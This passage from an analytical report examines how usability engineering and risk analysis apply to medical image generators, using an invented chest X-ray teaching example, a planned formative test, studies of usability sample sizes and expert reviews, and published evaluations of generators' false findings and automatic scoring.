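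If the generator is not a medical device, a team can borrow the usability process without being bound by it. ISO's companion report to IEC 62366-1, which contains no requirements, suggests that its guidance can also be useful for drug packaging, health IT software and other healthcare products. The team can ignore the submission categories and the minimum of 15 participants per user group. It also need not worry much about whether an accepted false finding meets the definition of a use error, since anything that could hurt somebody can go in the table.

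This process is borrowed from manufacturers, which can redesign a product when they find a problem. Both ISO and the FDA rank redesign as the best kind of safeguard, but a hospital that uses another company's generator usually can't do it. The hospital can instead change who checks the images, where staff store them and what staff tell students, although these measures rely more on people remembering to follow them.

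It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole process, from use specification to final test, on a medical image generator. A company could have done so without outsiders knowing, because it can keep the records in its own files.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a radiologist at a teaching hospital wants 60 chest X-rays for a course that teaches medical students to recognise common problems. The hospital has plenty of real X-rays, but getting permission to use them is slow and the rarer conditions are hard to find, so the radiologist uses a text-to-image generator instead. It takes a written request, returns one image at a time, and uses the request as a suggested label.

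A short use specification might describe the users as radiologists who teach, and who know chest X-rays well but know little about how generators work. They use the software at an office computer, often between other duties or after a day of reading real scans. The setting matters because ISO's 2020 amendment gives stress and length of shift as examples of factors in the use environment. The software is for teaching, and no patient is involved.

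The students are not users in the FDA's sense, because they never operate or handle the software. A team that followed the definition strictly would observe only radiologists. Yet any injury happens to a patient whom one of the students treats years later, and that patient is even further removed from the software than the students are.

The work divides into six tasks:

1. Request an image.
2. Inspect it.
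3. Accept or reject it.
4. Label it.
5. Export the finished set.
6. Teach with it.

Below is the first half of the URRA, with one row for each task. A full version would have several.

| Task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The radiologist types "clear lungs" and expects a normal chest, but the request leaves out the heart and bones | Students study an enlarged heart as an example of normal | A future doctor overlooks heart failure |
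| 2. Inspect | The radiologist asks for pneumonia, looks only at the pneumonia, and misses a false nodule in the other lung | Students study an image with a nodule that nobody mentions | A future doctor ignores a real nodule that is an early cancer |
| 3. Accept or reject | The radiologist asks for a collapsed lung and accepts a false finding as true: the line in the image is only a fold of skin | Students learn the wrong sign of a collapsed lung | A future patient has an unnecessary tube put into the chest |
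| 4. Label | The radiologist keeps the suggested label, "fluid around the lung", on an image that shows no fluid | Students learn to see fluid in a healthy chest | A future patient has an unnecessary procedure |
| 5. Export | The radiologist saves the images, without the word "synthetic", in a shared folder of real cases | A software developer takes the invented patients for real ones | Diagnostic software misses disease in real patients |
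| 6. Teach | A student asks about an odd shadow, and the radiologist makes up an explanation | Students learn a sign that no disease produces | A future patient receives the wrong diagnosis |

Task 3 needs some explanation. On an X-ray, the edge of a collapsed lung appears as a thin line, with no lung markings between it and the chest wall. A fold of skin pressed against the X-ray detector can also produce a line, but the lung markings continue beyond it. Radiologists know the difference, but one who has just asked the generator for a collapsed lung and sees a convincing line may not check for markings beyond it.

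In task 1, the radiologist asks only about the lungs, so an image with an enlarged heart matches the request but is unsuitable as an example of a normal chest.

The table omits the columns for severity and critical tasks because every row would have the same entries. Each error could contribute to serious harm, and the FDA's definition of a critical task covers tasks that "would or could" cause it. But if all six tasks are critical, the column doesn't help the team decide where to start. Ranking by severity works well for a glucose meter, where a single mistake can kill someone within hours. It works less well here because many things could stop an error from leading to harm. For example, most students will later see hundreds of real X-rays with an experienced doctor beside them, which will correct some of what they learned from bad images.

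The team therefore needs another way to set priorities, and it could consider how likely someone is to correct the error later. Task 5 looks worst on that basis, because a lecturer can withdraw a bad slide, but nobody has a reason to question synthetic images once they are in a folder of real cases.

### Which rows an analyst could write at a desk

The second half of the table gives a safeguard for each error, a way to test it, and whether an analyst could have found the error without watching anyone.

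| Task | Risk control measure | Way to test it | Desk or observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The request form has separate fields for lungs, heart and bones | Ask participants to request a normal chest | Desk |
| 2. Inspect | The software hides the request and asks for a description of the whole image | Supply an image with a false nodule far from the requested finding | Observed use |
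| 3. Accept or reject | A second radiologist, who has not seen the request, writes a diagnosis, and the team keeps the image only if the two match | Supply a skin fold in response to a request for a collapsed lung | Observed use |
| 4. Label | The label field starts empty | Supply an image without the requested fluid | Desk |
| 5. Export | The software prints "synthetic" across a corner of the image itself | Ask participants to save the set to a mock shared drive | Desk |
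| 6. Teach | Teaching notes advise lecturers to withdraw any image they cannot explain | Have a colleague play a student and point at a false finding | Observed use |

An analyst could write the rows for requesting, labelling and exporting with some confidence. In many kinds of software, people leave things out of requests, accept whatever a form suggests and lose track of where files came from. Complaints about earlier products would probably include examples of all three.

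The other rows depend on how radiologists behave when they look at images they have requested themselves. An entry such as "fails to notice the nodule" could describe several different events. The radiologist might never have looked at that part of the lung, might have looked and taken the nodule for a blood vessel, or might have recognised it and kept the image anyway because it seemed good enough for students. A safeguard that works for one of these may do nothing for the others. For example, asking for a description of the whole image might help a radiologist who did not look, but not one who mistook the nodule for a vessel.

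The example is invented, so all six rows come from desk analysis. "Observed use" therefore means that a team should not rely on the row until it has observed users. The teaching row is the least certain. Lecturers who cannot explain a shadow may say so, in which case the team could delete the row, or they may do something that no analyst would predict.

The safeguards are also guesses, and the FDA advises testing whether a safeguard works and whether it has introduced a new hazard. For example, a radiologist who has to describe 60 images might start typing "normal" without looking, and a colleague who read the description would be falsely reassured.

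For common conditions, a simpler option is for the radiologist to use real X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis instead of generating images. This fits one of the FDA's examples of safe design, which is to remove an interaction that could lead to error. The case for the generator is much stronger for rare conditions, but it probably had the fewest training images for those.

### Planning a formative session

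A formative session could test the doubtful rows and might reveal others. The plan below, which is for a prototype, is also invented.

The team recruits eight radiologists who regularly teach. Eight is just a manageable number to start with. Some of the radiologists are chest specialists and some are generalists, because expertise may affect which errors they notice. None works for the company or has seen the images before. The team schedules half of the sessions after a clinical shift, when many lecturers would prepare their slides.

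A generator is in some ways unusually easy to test, because participants can use the real software at an ordinary desk, while testing an infusion pump requires a manikin in place of the patient. But nobody can control which errors the generator will make during a session. The team therefore gives participants a list of 24 requests and connects the screen to a set of prepared images. After each request, the software pauses as if it were generating an image, then shows the matching one.

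Of the 24 images, 18 show what the request asked for, as far as three chest radiologists can tell. The other six contain known false findings:

- Two show a nodule in a chest that should be healthy.
- Two lack the disease that the participant requested.
- Two show a skin fold in place of a collapsed lung.

Six in 24 is probably more than a good generator would produce. But the researchers would have little chance of seeing a mistake in a session of reasonable length if there were fewer, and participants would soon become suspicious if there were more. Each participant receives the requests in a different order, so that tiredness does not always affect the same images.

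The team also has to choose where the false findings come from. It could ask the three chest radiologists to search a large batch of images for the generator's own errors. These errors would be realistic, but the test would leave out the most convincing ones because the radiologists wouldn't notice them. Or an artist could edit a nodule into a clean image. The team would then know exactly what was false and where, but the nodule might not look like one the generator would produce. It seems best to use some of each and record which is which.

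The session takes 90 minutes:

1. Introduction (5 minutes). The researcher explains that the study is about software for making teaching sets. The consent form mentions that the researchers will hold back some details until the end. Nobody warns the participants about false findings, although they may read the product's normal manual, including any caution in it.
2. Free requests (10 minutes). Participants write a few requests of their own for the real generator. The prepared list cannot reveal how people word requests, so this part covers the first task.
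3. Building the set (40 minutes). Participants work through the 24 requests on their own. They accept or reject each image, label the ones they keep and save the set to a shared drive. They have 100 seconds per image on average. They do not think aloud, because describing each image might make them look more carefully than usual.
4. Teaching (10 minutes). Participants present three accepted images to a colleague who plays a student. If they have accepted a false finding, the colleague points at it and asks what it is.
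5. First interview (10 minutes). The researcher asks what was confusing, what could go wrong if another lecturer used this set, and who might be affected. The questions do not mention false findings.
6. Disclosure and second interview (15 minutes). The researcher reveals that six images had known faults and lets the participant search for them before pointing them out. They discuss why each one got through or how the participant caught it. The researcher then repeats the questions about what could go wrong.

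Before the participant leaves, the researcher deletes the saved set, so that nobody takes home a lecture containing deliberate mistakes.

A warning at the beginning would ruin the third part of the session. Radiologists who know that some images are faulty will search for faults, so the result would show what they can detect when they try, rather than what they ordinarily do when they want to finish their slides. The second search, after the team reveals that some images are faulty, gives a rough measure of the difference. If a participant now finds four of the six faults but rejected only one before, the errors were visible but the radiologist was not looking for them. If the participant still finds only one, a reminder to check carefully is unlikely to help.

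The researchers record the screen, each decision, and any hesitation or zooming in. The FDA suggests automated recording for interactions that are too quick or subtle to observe. An eye tracker would be useful here because it could show whether a radiologist ever looked at the nodule. Without one, the researchers would have to rely on what participants say after learning the answer, and some will believe they had noticed the nodule when they hadn't.

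The results would not give a reliable error rate. Eight people is too few, the proportion of faulty images is artificial, and the FDA warns that participants in formative tests may be unrealistically careful, as radiologists with a researcher beside them probably will be. A false finding that they miss even then is a serious concern, and one that they catch might still be missed in ordinary use.

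### Coding the harms that radiologists name

The two interviews produce a list of harms in the participants' own words. Two researchers then code each remark independently and discuss any disagreements. They record who could be hurt, which task the problem starts in, whether the participant raised it before or after disclosure, and whether the URRA already contains it. The four invented remarks below show how this might work.

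| Remark | Who could be hurt | Task | Before or after disclosure | Already in the URRA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone will end up putting these in our research folder." | Patients whose scans the software reads | Export | Before | Yes |
| "They're all so tidy. Students will think disease always looks like this." | Future patients with less typical disease | Request | Before | No |
| "I asked for a collapsed lung, so I saw one." | Future patients | Accept or reject | After | Yes |
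| "Now I'd doubt our real teaching files as well." | Nobody directly | Teach | After | No |

The remark about tidy images would add a row to the table. Because the generator draws only typical cases, the set could mislead students even if every image in it were correct. An analyst going through the tasks one image at a time could easily miss this problem.

The remark about doubting real files is harder to classify, because a loss of trust does not meet ISO's definition of harm. But Granstedt and colleagues warn that even harmless hallucinations can make clinicians trust a system less and reduce its usefulness. The coders could record such remarks on a separate list to keep them without inflating the count of harms.

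Comparing the radiologists' remarks before and after disclosure would show how much they worked out for themselves. If they mention false findings only after the researcher has revealed them, they learned about the hazard from the session instead of discovering it, and the team should count those harms separately.

To find out whether the usability process works better than simply experimenting with the generator, the team would also need a second group of eight similar radiologists, who would spend the same 90 minutes typing any requests they liked and writing down the harms they could think of. Coders who did not know which group a remark came from would then count the distinct harms from each. The task-based group ought to identify more harms that begin with labelling, exporting and teaching, because the other group would have no reason to do any of those things. The second group might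 well find more kinds of strange image, since it could make hundreds of requests while the task-based group saw little beyond the 24 prepared images.

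## Usability experiments on how many problems test sessions find

The session planned above has eight radiologists, and a validation test needs at least 15 people from each user group. The evidence for such numbers comes from experiments in which researchers counted the interface problems found by testing ordinary software and medical devices. None of these experiments involved a generative model, so they cannot show how often clinicians notice a false finding. However, they apply fairly directly to a generator's menus, labels and export buttons, and their mathematics can be adapted to errors in the images.

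### How many problems a small group finds

Usability specialists long assumed that five participants were enough. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, checked this by testing 60 people with varied experience of computers and of the software, which Fox (2015) describes as a weekly time-sheet system. She then drew random groups from the 60, with 100 groups of each size, and worked out what share of the known problems each group had found. The FDA printed the results in its 2016 guidance:

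| People in the group | Worst group found | Average group found | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% | 9.3 |
| 10 | 82% | 95% | 3.2 |
| 15 | 90% | 97% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 97% | 99% | 1.1 |

Five people find most of the problems on average, but a company usually runs only one test and cannot know whether it has recruited a good group. Some of Faulkner's groups of five found 99% of the problems, while the worst missed almost half. Increasing the group from five to 15 raises the average by about 11 percentage points and the minimum by 35, so the main benefit of the extra people is protection against an unlucky sample.

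The percentages are probably too high, because the "known" problems are only those found in sessions with these 60 people. A problem that affects one user in 500 would most likely be missing from the total. Each group of 30 also contained half of the people whose sessions defined the total, so its percentage was almost certain to be high.

*With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?* (2013) reports a test of a prototype pump with 34 users. The test found a smaller share of the problems than much of the earlier literature would suggest. Results from small and moderate samples also varied widely, partly because the users differed so much. The paper recommends setting a target share of problems to find, estimating progress during the study, and recruiting more users until the test reaches the target.

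Another approach is to weigh the cost of each extra participant against the expected cost of the use errors the test would otherwise miss. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* applies this to a needle-free adrenaline injector. After the first 20 participants, the estimated best sample size was 100. The calculation counts the manufacturer's losses, so including all of the patients' losses might give a different number.

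### The formula behind the five-user rule

Suppose each participant has a probability *p* of encountering a certain problem. The chance that one participant misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* participants all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Human Factors International's *How many test participants* traces the five-user rule to a 1993 paper by Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer, who found that the probability *p* of one participant revealing a given problem averaged 0.31 across a set of projects. At that rate, five participants have a 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, chance of revealing the problem. If *p* is only 0.05, the chance is 23% with five participants and 54% with 15.

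The FDA lists three assumptions behind estimates of this kind and says that none of them "reflects the real world":

- The probability of encountering a problem is fixed and known. In practice, nobody knows it before the test.
- Every participant is equally likely to encounter each problem. In practice, this depends on their abilities and experience, how often they perform the task, and the conditions in which they work.
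- Encountering one problem does not change the chance of finding another. But a participant who cannot get past the login screen will not find any of the problems behind it.

An average *p* can also be badly misleading when some problems are much easier to find than others. If half of a product's problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%, the average is 31%, and the formula predicts that five users will find 84% of the problems. They would actually find about 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. A company that estimates *p* from its own test results will also tend to overestimate it, because the average leaves out problems that nobody found.

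Because the three assumptions fail, the FDA bases its minimum of 15 participants on Faulkner's results instead of the formula. It also notes that subtle problems take more participants to find, which is a concern for image generators because their most worrying errors are subtle almost by definition.

### Why errors in images are harder to find

A generator that fills in the label field with the user's request does so for every participant, so a test with 15 people gives the researcher 15 chances to see someone accept a wrong label. But a false nodule may appear in only one of 200 images, so the number of images matters as well as the number of people.

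Suppose a false finding occurs in one image in 200, and 15 clinicians each inspect 20 different images. Together they see 300 images, which contain 1.5 false findings on average. If the clinicians recognise every false finding they see, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%.

Participants probably won't recognise every false finding. If they recognise each one 40% of the time, the chance that a given image leads to a discovery falls from 0.005 to 0.002. The chance of at least one discovery in the whole test is 1 − 0.998^300, or about 45%. So a test of respectable size by the FDA's standards would probably end without anyone noticing a false finding.

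Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 images, or 75 clinicians at 20 images each. Even with perfect recognition, it would take about 600 images, or 30 clinicians.

These figures depend on the clinicians seeing different images. Usability researchers normally give everyone the same tasks. If a team did that here by generating 20 images and showing them to all 15 clinicians, there would be only a 10% chance that the set contained any false findings. Showing everyone the same images is useful for measuring how visible a known error is, but a poor way to look for new ones.

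Noticing one false finding is also much easier than noticing every kind. If the generator makes five kinds of error equally often, each occurs in one image in 1,000. If clinicians recognize 40% of the errors they see, the 15 clinicians have an 11% chance of noticing a given kind.

A test in which nobody notices a problem is weak evidence that the generator is safe. If one image in 40 contained a false finding and clinicians recognised 40% of those findings, they would still have a 5% chance of noticing none in 300 images.

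The calculation assumes that false findings occur at random across requests. If they cluster in requests for rare diseases because the training set had few examples of those diseases, the choice of requests could matter more than the number of clinicians. The calculation also assumes that a clinician's chance of recognising an error stays the same throughout the session, but a clinician who has just caught one false nodule will probably look harder for the next.

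The formula also doesn't account for how easily a researcher can see each kind of problem. A researcher usually learns about an interface problem when a participant has trouble. If a participant fails to notice a false finding, nothing visible happens, and the researcher learns about it only if somebody already knows the image is wrong. The prepared images in the session plan solve this only for errors the team has already collected.

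### User tests compared with expert reviews

The FDA insists on simulated use partly because analysts often fail to anticipate use errors. Experiments comparing user tests with expert reviews give this claim mixed support.

*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four ways of evaluating a pre-release version of HP-VUE, a graphical interface for the Unix operating system. Four interface specialists reviewed it over two weeks, alongside their other work. A human factors professional tested it with six PC users who did not know Unix. The users spent about three hours learning the software and two hours on ten tasks. One team of three software engineers checked it against 62 design guidelines, while another worked through seven tasks and considered what a user would know at each step.

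The specialists reported 105 problems, the user test revealed 31, and the two teams of engineers reported 35 each. Seven people then rated how severe the problems were. The most severe third included 28 of the specialists' problems and 18 from the user test, while the least severe third included 52 of the specialists' problems and two from the user test. The specialists therefore found a larger number of severe problems, but a typical problem from the user test was more severe than a typical one from the specialists.

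The severity ratings may favour the user test, because the raters could tell where a report had come from by phrases such as "users had trouble". But the specialists' total depended on having several of them, since none found more than 42 problems alone. The specialists took 35 hours, including the time they spent learning the software, compared with 199 for the user test.

Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries persuaded 17 leading usability teams to evaluate the same hotel booking website. Eight teams used expert review and nine tested it with users, and each could report up to 50 problems. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) sorted the roughly 600 reports into 145 distinct problems. Both methods found 72 of these, expert review alone found 34, and user testing alone found 39.

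Lauesen and Musgrove compared the results with chance to see whether either method was better. They treated each report of a problem as a ball dropped at random into one of 17 bowls, one for each team. If five teams report a problem and the methods are equally good, there is a 16% chance that exactly four of them will be user-test teams, so that split is unsurprising. Across all the problems, the pattern was close to what chance would produce.

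This does not mean that a company can always replace users with experts. The website was already running, so the reviewers could act as their own test users. They were also among the best in their field, and most of the obvious problems had probably been fixed before the experiment began. Lauesen's rule of thumb for early mock-ups is that reviewers find about half of the problems that users encounter, and that about half of the problems reviewers report do not trouble users.

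Two healthcare studies found less overlap. *A combination of two methods for evaluating the usability* (Khajouei and Farahani, 2020) examined the admissions and nursing parts of an Iranian hospital information system. Eight specialists reviewed the screens, and 35 students who had never worked with the system used it while thinking aloud. The two methods found problems of similar average severity but often of different kinds. Among the problems that only one method found, 33 from the user test slowed people down, compared with eight from the expert review.

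*Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support* (Rizvi, Faisal and colleagues, 2025) evaluates software that advises doctors on preventing blood clots after a brain injury. Three people reviewed the design, at first from screenshots, and five trauma clinicians used the software on invented patients. All 12 problems that the team rated major or catastrophic came from the sessions with clinicians.

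| Product | Expert review | User test | Found only by experts | Found only in user tests | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel website | 8 teams | 9 teams | 34 | 39 | 72 |
| Hospital information system | 8 specialists | 35 students | 163 | 154 | 106 |
| Brain injury software | 3 reviewers | 5 clinicians | 17 | 43 | 6 |

Of the studies here, the brain injury study best supports the FDA's claim, but its comparison was uneven. One of the three reviewers was an undergraduate in neuroscience, and screenshots cannot show what happens after a click. Also, 11 of the 66 distinct problems came from the test version of the hospital's records software rather than the product itself.

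Gray and Salzman (1998), in *Damaged Merchandise?*, examined five influential experiments that compared usability methods and warned that small features of an experiment's design can "cast large shadows" over the results. The number of people in each group is one such feature. Six users found fewer problems than four specialists in one study, and five clinicians found more than three reviewers in another, so neither total is strong evidence about the methods in general. More consistently, each method finds problems that the other misses.

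The distinction between experts and users is also less clear for the generator of teaching images than it was for the hotel website. The users are radiologists, and a company would also ask radiologists to review the images. The main difference is that a reviewer knows to look for faults.

### Disagreement between testing teams

The hotel experiment also shows that the list of problems a company receives depends a lot on which team runs the test. Of the 145 problems, 54 were each reported by only one team. One problem appeared in 16 of the 17 reports, and none appeared in all of them. Of the 39 problems that only user tests found, 24 were reported by only one team.

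Some of this disagreement comes from how problems are counted. Musgrove had to decide, for example, whether unreadable text on one screen and similar text on another were one problem or two. She chose one, because a careful developer who learned about either would fix both. Counting such problems separately would have produced a longer list with less agreement.

The teams had also recruited different users and given them different tasks, so some variation was inevitable. But evaluators disagree even when they watch the same sessions. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse recordings of the same four test sessions. Of the 93 problems identified in total, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% by just one.

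Even experienced evaluators miss many of the problems that others find. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analysed recorded sessions with five users. Nine of them watched moderated sessions, and each reported on average 33% of the problems that the nine found between them. The average rose to half for problems that at least one of the nine considered serious or critical. The other ten watched unmoderated sessions and reported on average 32% of all the problems their group found and 40% of the serious or critical ones.

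The professionals also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that more than one person reported, 24% in the moderated sessions and 30% in the unmoderated ones were rated "critical" by one professional and "minor" by another. This is a difficulty for a process that uses severity to decide what to investigate, though usability problems in ordinary software may be harder to rate than the medical consequences of a wrong insulin dose.

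A test with prepared images would avoid part of this problem. The researchers know where the false nodule is, and the software records whether the participant accepted the image, leaving little to interpret. Researchers would mostly disagree about why the participant accepted it and which harms the interviews revealed. Those judgements would also determine whether the task-based group or the group making free requests had identified more harms. If different researchers analysed the two groups, the difference between the researchers could easily be larger than the difference between the methods, so the same researchers should analyse both groups.

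### Whether a more realistic test finds more errors

Running a usability test in a hospital simulation costs much more than running it at a desk with printed screenshots. Marcilly, Monkman and colleagues (2024), in *Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity*, compared the two by testing a monitor that estimates how much pain an anaesthetised patient is in. The monitor analyses the heartbeat and displays an index from 0 to 100, where a low number suggests pain and a high number adequate pain relief.

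The researchers began with a risk analysis. They studied incident reports, complaints and published tests of earlier versions, and interviewed people who used similar devices. They identified eight possible use errors and rated one mild, four moderate and three severe. The severe ones were misunderstanding a high value, misunderstanding a low value, and failing to reset the monitor between patients, which would lead the user to rely on the previous patient's data.

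The researchers recruited 15 anaesthesiologists and 15 nurses who had not used the monitor before, and trained them at least two days before the test. Each participant completed five scenarios under both conditions, with different but equivalent patients. They varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

| | Less realistic | More realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Room | An office | A simulated resuscitation room, with background noise and the smell of disinfectant |
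| Patient | A spoken description | A mannequin with realistic physical reactions |
| Monitor | Printed screenshots and a video | A working monitor |
| Interruptions | None | Alarms from other equipment |
| Participant's task | Say what they would do | Do it |
| Use errors | 17 | 14 |
| Severe use errors | 12 | 12 |

Participants made slightly fewer errors in the realistic simulated room than in the office, and no additional types of error. They made five of the eight predicted errors, four of them in both conditions. The fifth, relying on a poor-quality signal, occurred only in the office. The most common error was misunderstanding a low value, which six people did in the office and seven in the simulated room. More than half of the participants made no errors in either condition.

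The researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant because there were so few errors, and a gap of three could easily be chance. They still recommend realistic tests for problems that depend on the setting, and suggest using cheap tests earlier and more often. They attribute the similar results partly to the screenshots looking much like the real monitor, and to the participants' work being mainly to interpret what was on it.

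Inspecting a generated image is also mostly interpreting a display, so a modest office test might work well for it, but the image would have to be realistic. A printed screenshot is good enough for reading a number, but it could hide a small nodule or prevent a radiologist from zooming in on it. The lecturer making slides works in an ordinary office anyway. Radiologists reading patients' processed scans work under different pressures, and a quiet test with 20 images might miss errors caused by haste or interruptions.

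The risk analysis had listed every error that participants made. This supports desk methods, but the analysts had unusually good material, including complaints and tests of earlier versions of the same monitor. The researchers had also written the scenarios around the eight errors they expected. A team working on a new image generator would have much less history to use, and its list would probably miss more errors.

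Marcilly and colleagues suspect they would have seen more severe errors if participants had needed to act on the readings, for example by adjusting a drug or talking to a colleague. A session in which radiologists only inspect images could have the same limitation.

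## Studies that probe image generators with prompts

A usability test with 15 clinicians may cover only a few hundred images, which is too few to reveal a generator's rarer errors. Testers who explore the generator with prompts can cover many more, because they do not have to follow an ordinary user's tasks and can keep requesting images for as long as a person or software is available to check them.

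### Choosing requests and judging images

Researchers often write the prompts themselves, for example by filling in a template with different diseases. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* suggests that prompts based on real radiology reports may better reflect how clinicians describe disease.

A researcher who publishes only the strangest images shows that an error can happen, but not how often. To estimate a rate, the researcher has to choose the prompts in advance, generate several images for each, and keep them all. Several are needed because the same prompt gives a different image every time.

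In *CRAFT* (2026), two physicians each ranked chest X-rays that several generators had made for the same diagnosis, across 100 cases. A ranking shows which generator is better, but even the top-ranked image could contain a false finding.

Some failures, such as demographic bias, are visible only across a large set of images. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* covers 9,060 pictures of people with 29 diseases, made by four general image generators. Twelve raters recorded the apparent sex, age, weight and ethnicity of each person, and the researchers compared the totals with statistics on real patients. White people and people of normal weight appeared too often.

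### Impossible requests and ordinary ones

In *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, Das, Sakib and Ahmed tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old. One of their requests was for a chest X-ray that clearly showed toe fractures, which is impossible. GPT-4o laid finger bones over the chest. Gemini produced separate X-rays of a chest and a foot, with a note that a chest X-ray cannot show toes. But when they asked for an abdominal CT scan of an injured forearm joint, Gemini drew the forearm bones across the abdomen. On 50 impossible requests, GPT-4o produced implausible content 66% of the time and Gemini 30%.

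A lecturer is unlikely to make such a request, and any radiologist would reject the result. By the FDA scientists' definition, these images are ordinary errors, not hallucinations, at least when the user is a radiologist. But they show that a model may generate a nonsensical image when it should flag a problem with the request.

The ordinary requests are closer to real use, but it is less clear that the models failed. When Das and colleagues asked for a chest X-ray of a patient with fluid around the lung, both models put the fluid on the right. When they asked for a cyst in the kidney, GPT-4o put it on the left and Gemini on the right. They object that these conditions can occur on either side or both, so trainees might learn to associate them with one side. But a right-sided image is a correct response to a request that names no side. Showing a bias would require many images in which a model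 kept putting the condition on the same side, since two models that each chose a side at random would agree half the time.

Another request was for an abdominal CT scan of a patient "after CRS surgery for colon cancer". Both models added surgical clips or staples, which Das and colleagues count as unrequested. But the request mentioned surgery, and surgeons leave clips inside patients, so a radiologist might consider the clips realistic.

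Das and colleagues refer to "expert informed criteria" but do not name any clinicians who judged the images, and they show only about ten images. These examples are useful for starting a list of possible errors, but not for estimating how common those errors are.

### Tests of newer generators

Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026), in *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, ran a more systematic test with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned a published list of ten feared diagnostic errors in children's brain, neck and spine emergencies into 22 scenarios. To imitate a trainee radiologist with no special skill in writing prompts, they used a fixed template and filled in the finding, the type of scan and the viewing plane. Each model made five images per scenario, and the researchers kept all 220.

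Eight paediatric radiologists marked each image as suitable or unsuitable for teaching, without knowing which model had made it. Only 19 images (8.6%) were marked suitable by more than half of the radiologists. Of these, 14 came from GPT-5 and five from Gemini. The P value for that difference is 0.031 in the abstract, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.052 in the results, which is above it.

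Many of Gemini's errors were obvious. It repeatedly drew rib-like bones around the brain, and in one image the two halves of the brain resembled kidneys. GPT-5 made some subtler mistakes, such as putting air inside a brain cavity that should contain only fluid, but all eight radiologists accepted one of its images of a skull fracture.

Of GPT-5's 110 images, 59 were accepted by at least one radiologist and 14 by a majority, so 45 were accepted only by a minority. A lecturer who makes slides alone could easily be in that minority, with nobody else there to object.

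These figures do not give a rate of false findings, because an image may be unsuitable for teaching without being false. The radiologists also knew that every image was synthetic, and they saw no real scans that could have shown how strict they were. The images date from August to November 2025, so newer models may do better.

The failures in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) were often harder to see. The researchers used Nano Banana, Google's image generator and editor, to make four types of medical image. In one test, an expert looked at 50 pairs of ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck and tried to say which image in each pair was meant to show the person with the higher body mass index. The expert was right for 18 pairs, wrong for 16 and unable to tell for the other 16. The images scored an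 average of 4 out of 5 for plausibility, even though they did not reliably show what the researchers had requested.

Adding these images to a training set still modestly improved software that estimates BMI, and Peng and colleagues are not sure why. A developer who checked only that the images looked real and that the software improved would have noticed nothing wrong.

The researchers also generated Doppler ultrasound images, which combine a picture of an artery with measurements of the blood flowing through it. Each part was recognisable, but the narrowing in the picture did not always match the blood flow. Only someone who knows how the two should agree would find that sort of error. Peng and colleagues also warn that a prompt for an older person's artery that doesn't mention disease may produce large plaques or severe narrowing. Such an addition would be easy to believe because many older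 people have plaques.

### Checking images automatically

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers have looked for software to evaluate generated images. Common measures compare the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones. *M3-Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of this kind for CT and MRI scans and warns that an image can score well on standard measures and still contain hallucinated findings.

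Cronshaw, Vilouras and colleagues (2026), in *CSEval*, compare each image with its request instead. Their method turns the image back into words:

1. A generator makes a chest X-ray from a request such as "moderate right pleural effusion", meaning fluid around the right lung.
2. MAIRA-2, an AI model that writes radiology reports, describes the image. The software keeps only the sentences that MAIRA-2 can tie to a particular place in it.
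3. Another model, RadGraph-XL, extracts the medical findings, body parts and relations between them from both the request and the report.
4. The software calculates how far the two sets overlap.

The measure of overlap is the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*), the share of the report's items that are also in the request, and recall (*R*), the share of the request's items that are also in the report:

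F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the request contains four items, the report contains five, and three appear in both. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and the F1 score is about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

Cronshaw and colleagues generated 310 images, ten for each of 31 prompts. A radiologist with four years' experience rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 (no match) to 2 (strong match).

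| Requested finding | Average F1 score (0–1) | Average radiologist's rating (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.528 | 1.700 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.163 | 1.621 |
| White patches in the lung | 0.105 | 0.920 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.043 | 0.144 |

The software ranked the four findings in the same order as the radiologist, which none of the three older measures did. The software and the radiologist both gave their lowest scores to images meant to show a collapsed lung, because the generator almost never drew one.

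Agreement on individual images was weaker. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures rank every pair of images the same way and 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.375. If ties are ignored, the software and the radiologist would agree on which of two images was better about 69% of the time. For the best of the older measures, tau was 0.291, which corresponds to about 65% agreement. The new score may help a developer find the diseases that a generator draws badly, but it is too unreliable for approving individual images.

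The F1 scores are also hard to interpret on their own. The radiologist thought the images of fluid were nearly as good as those of enlarged hearts, but the fluid images' scores were less than a third as high. Cronshaw and colleagues acknowledge that sentence length and formatting can affect the score, which may explain some of the gap.

A more serious problem for a search for harms is that the radiologist rated only the requested disease, its severity and its location. An extra nodule would not have lowered the rating, so the comparison cannot show whether the software detects unrequested findings. In principle it can, because precision falls when the nodule appears in the report, but if MAIRA-2 misses the nodule, the score does not change.

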